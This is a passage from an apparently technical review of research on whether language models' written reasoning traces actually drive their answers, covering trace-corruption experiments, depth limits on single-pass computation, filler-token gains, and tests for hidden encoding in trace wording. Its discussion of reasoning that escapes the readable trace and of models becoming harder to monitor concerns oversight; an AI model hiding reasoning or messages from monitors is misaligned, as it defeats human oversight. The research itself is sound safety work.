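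Garcia then removed only the sentence that states the answer and repeated the experiment on 300 problems. Corrupting the end now lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points before. Corrupting the middle now had the largest effect, a drop of about 6 points. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Corrupting the end cut its accuracy from 69% to 6% when the trace stated the answer, but only from 54% to 51% when that sentence was removed.

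The comparison was harder to interpret for Qwen 2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 61% to 27% when Garcia replaced the answer sentence with a neutral one. Garcia therefore separately analyzed the 76 problems the model solved in both formats. On those, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points with the answer sentence and 11 without it. This evidence is weaker because the problems were chosen after seeing the results, but it supports the same conclusion.

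In a more direct test, Garcia kept the reasoning steps correct and changed only the final sentence, so that it stated the wrong number. The table shows how often models answered correctly with the right and the wrong final sentence, and how often they gave the wrong number from that sentence.

| Model | Parameters | Correct, right sentence | Correct, wrong sentence | Followed wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
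| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The zero for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on the format. Garcia used a more forceful version of the wrong sentence for some models, including this one. With the plainer version, the same model answered correctly 41% of the time and followed the wrong sentence 59% of the time. In the same format, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model followed it 6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 1%. So larger models in this family did follow the wrong sentence less often, though Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B show that models with 14 billion parameters aren't always resistant.

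The reasoning still had some influence on the smaller models. In another experiment, Garcia combined correct and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong final sentences. Qwen 2.5-3B got 95% right when only the reasoning was wrong, 40% when only the final sentence was wrong, and 2% when both were wrong. The final sentence mattered more, but when it was wrong, correct reasoning still led the model to many right answers.

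The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final sentence 69% of the time even when it had written the preceding steps itself.

If a model's working leads it to write "The answer is 24" and it then copies 24 into its final answer, the working still produced that answer, so copying doesn't show that the steps in these traces had no effect. Garcia tested how a model arrives at the sentence it copies by letting Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems and stopping it along the way. It answered correctly 1.5% of the time with no steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. The answers were not available at the start, so the model needed to write the steps on these problems.

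Garcia presents one of the experiments as a rerun of the 2023 protocol on GSM8K, but Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K. They also let the model write the rest of the solution after planting a mistake, including the sentence that states the answer, rather than corrupting a fixed solution. A changed answer in their test therefore usually means that the mistake affected the model's later reasoning. The exception is a mistake planted in the sentence that states the answer.

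The truncation results are more open to doubt. On AQuA, answers mostly settled in the last two sentences, where the model both finishes its calculation and states the result. Lanham and colleagues could have separated the effects of these two steps by deleting the statement of the answer and cutting the trace again. Without that comparison, the area of 0.44 is good evidence that the model could not reach its final answers from the question and the early sentences alone, but it does not reliably show which later sentence those answers depended on.

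Garcia recommends three controls for any study that corrupts traces:

1. *Question only.* Check that the model is significantly more accurate with the trace than with just the question. Otherwise it may be bypassing the trace, and its resistance to corruption proves nothing.
2. *Format.* Record where the traces state the final answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible source of error.
3. *All positions.* Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately and report every result.

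Garcia also suggests repeating the whole experiment without the answer sentence and comparing the two patterns. These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but the question-only control needs a change. It relies on accuracy, so it would exclude LogiQA, where the 2023 model scored 42% without a trace and 43% with one even though its traces often changed its answers. Comparing the model's answers to each question with and without a trace would keep such cases in.

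## Answers without written steps

The content of a reasoning trace can have no effect on the model's answer only if the model could have reached that answer without it. A model's ability to answer without writing anything meaningful therefore limits how many of its traces could have no effect. Researchers have studied this ability by proving what a network of fixed depth can and cannot compute, and by making models answer immediately or after meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers.

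### Why depth limits a single forward pass

The following two questions each require three facts. The first is "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of lanthanum, tungsten and carbon?" The second is "On what day of the month was the person born who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum?"

| Round | Sum of three atomic numbers | Birthday of a prizewinner |
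|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lanthanum 57, tungsten 74, carbon 6 | Lanthanum 57, so the year is 1957 |
| 2 | 57 + 74 + 6 = 137 | The 1957 winner was Albert Camus |
| 3 | | Camus was born on the 7th |

A network can look up all three atomic numbers at once, but it must identify Camus before it can look up the birthday. With thirty facts instead of three, the sum would need one round of lookups and about five rounds of adding in pairs, while the chain would need thirty rounds of lookups.

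Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If the model writes no intermediate results, each round of lookups that depends on an earlier round must therefore happen in a later layer. Filler tokens allow more lookups in parallel, but not more rounds. Writing "1957" does allow more rounds, because every layer is then available again for the next one.

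Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count elementary operations instead of layers because layers differ in how much computation they perform. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable token to the next. For the smallest Google Gemma 3 model they analysed, which has 1 billion parameters, they calculated an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. By this formula, adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt raises the bound from about 4,450 to 4,453. Writing a 300-token trace instead allows up to 300 sequential passes, each building on the last. Most of the operations are sums and products inside a layer, so 4,450 of them represent far fewer reasoning steps.

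The argument assumes that information can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only as text. Some newer designs break this assumption by feeding internal states back in directly or running the same layers repeatedly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. According to Redwood Research, the safety organisation that published the work, none of these models that reason in text exceeds 17,000 on the paper's measure. Companies do not disclose the depth of their closed models. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's Astra is much harder to monitor through its trace than earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth could explain this, but the cause is unclear.

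### What the theorems establish

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single forward pass of a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. A function is in TC⁰ if circuits can compute it with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The theorem assumes that the transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and that the number of bits it uses to store each number is proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

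TC⁰ includes sorting, division, multiplication and adding up a list of numbers. Long multiplication therefore does not strictly require written working, although it is a natural example of a problem that calls for it.

Filler tokens do not let a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that adding a polynomial number of dots makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. The dots may still help with problems inside TC⁰ that require checking many combinations at once. By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, prove that a transformer that writes a trace of polynomially many tokens can solve problems that no single pass can.

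That separation depends on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuit depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. No conjecture is needed if the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits. A single pass then cannot even determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

The older theorems about traces show that some transformer, with suitable weights, could solve a problem by writing. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead proved limits that apply to any given transformer, however a company trained it. They define a task's *ceiling* as the highest accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Their main theorem concerns replacing a model's trace with something that does not depend on the trace's content, such as dots or the question again:

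Accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

If a model scores 90% with its trace on a task where shallow circuits can score at most 30%, then erasing the trace must lower its score by at least 60 points. This is because inserting the replacement text and then answering takes a fixed number of passes, so the whole procedure is a shallow circuit and cannot score above 30%.

Two further theorems describe the trace. First, no shallow computation can closely imitate the traces that lift a model above the ceiling, so their tokens must build on one another over many rounds. Second, a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished trace, because the model answers in one pass after the trace ends. None of these results requires the trace to be accurate or even readable.

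### When erasing the trace costs nothing

By this theorem, a trace can be erased without lowering accuracy only if the ceiling is at least as high as the model's accuracy with the trace. He and colleagues make the stronger claim that erasing the trace never lowers accuracy on tasks with a ceiling of 100%, which they expect to include much classification and routing. Their own experiments show that this does not always hold.

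Researchers trained small transformers to work out the combined result of a sequence of moves. In one version, the moves are like turns of a dial with 60 positions. Adding up the turns gives the answer, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. In another, the moves are equivalent to rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 60 possible orientations. The order of the rotations matters, and counting them does not help. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, the highest possible accuracy on long sequences is about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

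Models trained to write the running result after every move scored 100% on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the experimenters erased the trace, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60 on the rotations, as the theorem predicts, but it fell just as far on the dial, because these models had never learned to add up the turns in one pass. Models trained without a trace did learn to do this. On another task where a shallow method could score 100%, models trained without a trace reached only 25% because training did not find that method. So erasing the trace does not reduce accuracy when a shallow method exists and the model has learned it, but the theorem covers only whether the method exists.

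The ceiling also describes what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't show whether a particular ten-step problem needs a trace. Without a trace, a two-layer model could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. But a trained model can do far less than its depth permits. Qwen3-32B, a much deeper open reasoning model, tracked four rotations described in words correctly 62% of the time with its trace and at most 3% of the time without it.

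He and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Replacing the traces with filler lowered their scores on the MATH-500 collection by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder American school competition. Nobody knows the ceilings of these collections, so the theory predicts no particular number, but the models clearly depended on what the traces contained.

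Shuffling the sentences of the trace, by contrast, changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens was about as harmful as erasing the whole trace. This is consistent with the model finding the sentence that states the answer and copying it in a final pass, as in Garcia's experiments. The order of the reasoning may still have mattered while the model was writing it.

### Dots in place of reasoning

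Early experiments suggested that language models could not use meaningless tokens. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, and neither did Kshitij Sachan in separate tests. The models tested included Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Pfau and colleagues investigated whether the design of transformers prevented models from using such tokens or whether the models had simply not learned how.

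The main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of small groups of digits and asks whether any three groups add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three groups give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The network can add a different pair of groups at each dot, and in the next layer it can check whether some third group completes the sum. The final position then only has to detect whether there was a match at any dot.

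Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers from scratch. On lists of twelve groups, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many passes through the data. In an easier task, the model had to count pairs that sum to zero, but the key for decoding the digits appeared only at the end of the input. It scored 94% with dots, 95% with a written trace and 79% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

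The model needed unusual training data to learn to use the dots. Half of the successful model's examples contained traces that listed the sum of every pair, which the model can compute in parallel using the dots. When the model trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of fourteen groups, no better than without dots. Models trained on traces in which earlier results determined what to check next also failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

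Most written human reasoning is adaptive in this way, which gave some reason to expect that models trained on ordinary text would not learn the trick. Pfau and colleagues left open the possibility that larger models might.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems in recent models

By late 2025 some models had learned to use filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. He assembled this new collection because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of the better-known problems, regardless of their difficulty, which suggested it had memorised them.

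Each prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to give only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for reasoning. He then added either a count from 1 to 300 after the problem or more copies of the problem. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5, including controls he ran after a reader suggested the model might be responding to the wording of the prompt.

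| What the model received or wrote before answering | Correct |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 45.2% |
| The problem and a count to 300 | 51.0% |
| The problem and 300 words of dummy Latin text | 51% |
| The problem five times | 51.2% |
| A count to 300, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| A promise of filler tokens, but no filler | 45.8% |
| A written trace of up to 12,000 tokens | 90.6% |

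The controls are convincing because promising extra space had almost no effect, while providing it helped even when it was described unflatteringly. Counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, so the benefit levels off.

On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, a count to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing on either set of problems, and Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to gain measurably from repeated problems. Newer models were also much more accurate without any help. On the competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 11%, GPT-4 17% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 46%.

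One of the octopus-themed problems that Opus 4.5 solved without a reasoning trace was to count the ways the police can handcuff eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Given five copies of each problem, the model correctly answered about half of those that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on general-knowledge and science questions. Smaller open models generally gained more than larger ones, unlike in studies where more capable models benefited most. The larger models may have had less room to improve on those questions.

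#### Chains of facts

Problems like the Camus question test consecutive steps more directly. Earlier results were mixed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combinations. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

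Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that combined facts they already knew in ways unlikely to appear in their training data. Adding a count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

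Gemini's figures are less reliable because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. He scored any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but could not completely rule out reasoning that the service did not return.

Models were better at adding several independent facts than at following a chain of equally many, as the depth argument predicts, but Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference. He also put tables of the relevant facts in Opus 4.5's prompt, so that it only had to match entries. With repeated prompts, it then followed three steps perfectly and four more than 75% of the time. The failure on four natural facts therefore does not show that four steps are too many for one pass. Recalling facts seems to use up much of the available depth, or to happen too late in the network for the next recall to follow.

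#### Results from 2026

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on similar arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers, with and without a count to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
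| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

For the models marked with asterisks, the experimenters could not place text at the start of the reply, and they warn that this may have affected which answers they could count. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is therefore doubtful. The increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is remarkable if the setting that turns off reasoning worked completely, but outsiders cannot check this in a closed model. Several models score above 95% on multiplication, which is consistent with the theory because multiplication is in TC⁰.

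Some of the benefit of filler may not come from working on the problem. In one test of an open model, Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, and the filler still improved multiplication. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

On other tasks, researchers have found evidence of the calculation in the model's internal activations. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used problems such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", where the model must find that da is 81 before it can reach 164. Filler raised accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another open model. The researchers could often read the value of the middle variable by translating the activations at the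 filler positions into tokens.

They then copied the activations at the filler positions from one problem into another that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. On average, the first problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The copying changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6%. The contents of the filler positions therefore affected the answer but were not its only source.

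Although these equations are sequential, the gain doesn't contradict the theory, because a chain this short can fit within one pass. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with and without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. Filler seems to make short chains more reliable without making longer ones possible.

### What a six-point gain shows about ordinary traces

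The gain weakens the conclusion from the 2023 tests that a trace helps only through its content. With recent models, part of the benefit may come from the extra positions the model can compute over, so a fair test should compare a trace against both filler and no trace.

Filler gave Opus 4.5 only a small part of the benefit of a written trace on Greenblatt's problems. A trace added 45.4 points and filler added 5.8, about an eighth as much. Traces are usually longer than 300 tokens, but filler beyond that length did not help further, so length alone is unlikely to explain the rest of the trace's benefit.

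These figures also give a rough minimum for how often the model needed the trace to solve a problem. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with a trace and 51.0% with filler, so it solved at least 39.6% of them only when it could write its reasoning. Luck on single runs could account for a few of these, but not for most.

For the 51% of problems solved without a trace, a trace may have had no effect on the answer or may have been a redundant cause of it. Accuracy without a trace cannot distinguish these two possibilities. The share of such problems depends on the model and the prompt. It includes nearly all of the arithmetic problems in the 2026 tests for GPT-5.5, and better prompting could reveal more such problems for other models.

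It does not follow from these experiments that models use the words of ordinary traces as filler while reasoning about something else. The extra positions in the experiments had no other use, whereas a model writing a real trace can put an intermediate result into words. Brauer and colleagues compared the two cases on their equations and found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values had been spread across the positions. They made this comparison by eye on one type of problem, but it suggests that the model was working out each step as it wrote.

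## Edits to the traces of reasoning models

The traces in the 2023 tests averaged four sentences. A reasoning model often writes hundreds, in which it checks results, drops approaches and starts again. If an experimenter damages such a trace, the model has many chances to recover and reach the right answer.

To measure how often this happens, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) edited the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models and sampled about 2.9 million continuations. The models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and five are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

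### Seven ways to disturb a trace

The researchers used 600 competition math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and found the steps closest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. At each of these points, they made an edit, deleted everything after it, and had the same model continue the trace eight times.

In one problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number produces a number 12 less than nine times the original. If the original is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The table shows the seven edits, with examples from this problem.

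| Edit | Type | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step | Benign | The new number is 500 + 10a + b, where a and b are the original digits |
| Paraphrase | Benign | The whole trace so far, in different words |
| Random characters | Neutral | The latest step, made unreadable by random symbols |
| Wikipedia paragraph | Neutral | A passage on the US government's power to end slavery |
| Wrong next step | Adversarial | The new number is 500 plus the original, which is 12 less than nine times the original |
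| False statement | Adversarial | Nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front |
| Unrelated reasoning | Adversarial | The start of a line of thought about bias in machine learning |

Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary language model, wrote all the edits except the neutral ones. The steps it wrote as errors were not always wrong. The "wrong" step in this example is true because it only restates the problem, so the reasoning model had no error to recover from.

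R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait" soon after four of these edits. It checked the correct step by putting a 5 in front of 23, then accepted the step. It dismissed the Wikipedia passage because the passage was about slavery, not a two-digit number. It rejected the false statement and went back to the relation given in the problem. After the unrelated opening, it wrote about facial recognition for a while before writing that it had gone off track.

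The study's main measure is *majority robustness*, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations end in the right answer. The measure is lenient, since a model that got each continuation right with a probability of 0.8 would score about 0.94. The researchers also report how often at least one continuation is right and how often all eight are.

### Which edits did damage

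Majority robustness was close to 1 in most conditions. The percentage of individual continuations that reached the right answer shows the differences more clearly. In each cell of this table for the mathematics problems, the first number is for an edit 10% of the way through the trace and the second is for an edit 90% of the way through.

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
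|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step | 85.1 / 96.2 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 99.4 / 98.9 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Paraphrase | 79.1 / 94.5 | 81.3 / 96.9 | 99.1 / 99.1 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| Random characters | 80.2 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 98.5 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0 / 83.1 | 98.0 / 99.1 | 84.7 / 76.5 | 93.2 / 95.7 |
| Wrong next step | 81.6 / 93.3 | 98.8 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 99.7 |
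| False statement | 82.9 / 93.7 | 99.0 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 99.8 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 82.5 / 87.4 | 91.8 / 98.8 | 96.6 / 87.7 | 48.7 / 80.4 |

Inserting a correct next step is the best available baseline, because it interrupts the trace without damaging it. Compared with that baseline, inserting a wrong step early in the trace lowered the smallest model's score by 3.5 points and the other three models' scores by less than half a point. Inserting irrelevant text did more harm than inserting false mathematics.

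Von Recum and colleagues report that early edits were usually followed by more wrong answers than late ones. The content of the edits explains only part of this difference. Even with a correct step as the edit, the smallest model scored 11 points lower when the edit came 10% of the way through the trace than when it came at 90%. The original traces had all led to the right answer, so an early edit makes the model redo nearly all of a successful solution, most of which a late edit would preserve. QwQ-32B was an exception, since irrelevant text harmed it more when it came late.

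Larger models generally recovered more often, although an unrelated opening derailed the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE model far more than the smallest model. The choice of problems also favored the larger models, because the researchers kept only problems that all nine models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved. These problems were well within the larger models' abilities, and the near-perfect scores may not carry over to problems that a model can barely solve.

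Recovery often made traces much longer. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by between 53% and 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step added 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, which was 3 to 18 percentage points more than a correct step added in the same model. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces more than four times as long after every kind of edit, so its results are little help in estimating how much length repairing an error adds.

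### Recovery does not make a trace idle

If a model reaches the right answer despite an error in its trace, the trace may still have affected the answer, because the model may have corrected the error there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* explicitly concludes that such a trace had no effect, even though it distinguishes models that silently bypass an error from models that correct it in writing.

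The conclusion holds for the planted sentence but not for the whole trace. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected the false statement about multiples of nine, it wrote the correct relation, and the rest of its solution could build on that line. The experiment triggered this correction, which is a backup cause that in this case works through the text. An experimenter would have to corrupt the correction too to find out whether the answer depended on it.

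Von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into reasoning traces for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still answered correctly 99% of the time after five errors, while the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63% after one error to 46% after five. But each paragraph of its own reasoning gave the model another chance to correct the errors.

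In another experiment, the researchers had one model continue an edited trace that another had started, and the result depended much more on which model continued the trace than on the text it was given. QwQ-32B was majority-robust on 97% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces from the 30% point. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it was majority-robust on only 67%, about the same as on its own traces.

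#### Following, correcting or ignoring an error

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. The steps came from the dataset, so the experiment tests how models respond to reasoning they did not write. Several of the models, including GPT-4o mini, are not reasoning models.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of the total away. When the researchers changed the total in the reasoning from 56 to 54, GPT-4o mini answered 27, half of the altered total, instead of 28. In another problem, they changed 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the number in writing and called the 89 a typo. Mistral Large also recovered in writing, but it recalculated everything without pointing out the error.

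The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for each of the five corruptions.

| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 | gain of 1 |
| Result in a different unit | 8.6 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 2.8 | 7 | 0 | gain of 1 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
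| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | gain of 1 |

The abstract describes losses of 20% to 30% from unit changes even in the largest models, but the detailed results show that these models lost only 1 to 8 points. The changed values were also still correct, but in different units, such as seconds instead of minutes. Some questions did not specify a unit, so the scoring may have counted reasonable answers as wrong.

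Missing steps barely affected the larger models, but these models may still have needed the steps, because they were free to write them themselves. A truncation test does not allow this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the missing steps even when the partial solution ended with "Therefore, the answer is:".

Models sometimes reach the right answer without correcting an error planted in their trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the models also recovered on newly created problems that were not public. The models might still have corrected the error in writing, by solving the problem again in the response that follows the trace.

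Qwen3-4B corrected errors openly much more often, in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of cases from the harder MATH-500 collection.

#### When the whole trace is wrong

Models recover much less reliably when the edit goes beyond a single step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models off with empty rambling, a solution to a different question, or an incorrect solution to the right question. In one problem, the correct answer was 3/56, but the planted reasoning arrived at 1/9 and included a statement that it was trustworthy.

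All the models did worse, especially after irrelevant or incorrect reasoning. They could usually recognise irrelevant reasoning when Yang and colleagues asked them to judge it, but they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own trace. Short irrelevant openings disrupted larger models more than smaller ones in three model families, including EXAONE Deep. This is consistent with the EXAONE model's low score in the later study.

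The drop in accuracy when a trace contained a wrong solution is strong evidence that traces influence final answers. However, the incorrect traces often stated a final answer, so the models may have copied it without following the argument, as in Garcia's experiments.

### What "wait" contributes

The word "wait" in the example fits a wider pattern of models expressing doubt after an edit. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences suggested this. The share rose sharply after neutral and adversarial edits, rose less when the edit was a correct step, and returned to normal within about five sentences. On a test set of 400 sentences, the labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 94% of the time.

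The researchers conclude that expressing doubt is an important way for models to recover. Traces that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt, but this is only a correlation. A model may write "Wait" because it has already detected the problem, in which case the word would be a by-product of the recovery.

The researchers tested the word's effect more directly by placing "Wait" after every edit to the logic traces. Majority robustness rose by 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning 10% of the way through the trace, and by 6.7 points at 90%. It rose by about a point or less after wrong steps and false statements, partly because most models already recovered from them. For edits at 10%, EXAONE-Deep-32B gained the most, an average of 10.9 points, while QwQ-32B gained 0.3.

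In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably after incorrect reasoning but only a little after irrelevant reasoning. In their experiment, the planted text replaced the start of the model's own reasoning, whereas the models in the later study had usually worked on the right problem before the interruption. A prompt to reconsider may help more when the model has earlier work to return to.

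Studies that remove words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" from undisturbed traces have found that many of these words are unnecessary. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that preventing models from writing them shortens traces while keeping accuracy acceptable. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) objects that blocking all of them can disrupt reasoning. A more selective method, from *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025), shortened the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 28.7% on AIME 2024 without lowering accuracy.

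These results are compatible with the "Wait" experiment. A model that pauses to reconsider has little to fix if its trace is already on track, but after an interruption the pause may be what brings it back to the problem.

### Hidden code or useful words

In the newer study, paraphrasing did more damage than planted errors did in all five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and in Nvidia's Nemotron model, although it should have been the most harmless edit because it preserves the content of the reasoning. When the edit came 10% of the way through the trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 81.3% of continuations right after a paraphrase and 99.0% after a correct step. In 2023, paraphrasing had left accuracy almost unchanged.

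Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases removing useful expressions of doubt, a simpler explanation than a hidden code in the original wording. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt, less than half the usual share, and only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next did. In the two-digit problem, the model had written that there might be a simpler way than splitting the number into digits. The paraphrase turned this suggestion into a decision to use N.

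The evidence fits poorly with the idea that models hide information in the wording of their traces. Early paraphrases did the most harm, even though an edit 10% of the way through a trace leaves little earlier text that could hide information, and the model writes everything after it in its own words. Early paraphrases also had almost no effect on QwQ-32B, EXAONE-Deep-32B or Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

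The explanation based on doubt is also incomplete. Paraphrasing shortened traces in seven of the nine models, which the researchers link to premature conclusions. But QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, while Nemotron's more than tripled in length and its accuracy still fell. The distilled models may be more sensitive to an unfamiliar style because they learned to reason by imitation. Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of sampled mathematical paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content could explain part of an 18-point drop, but probably not all.

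On the logic problems, restoring doubt by adding "Wait" after a paraphrase 10% of the way through the trace raised majority robustness by 3 points.

#### Training on paraphrases

Fabien Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Anthropic, 2025) tested for a hidden code in reasoning traces without showing a model an unfamiliar style partway through its reasoning. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model to write traces like the originals and another to write traces like the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried important information, the second copy should have performed much worse than the first.

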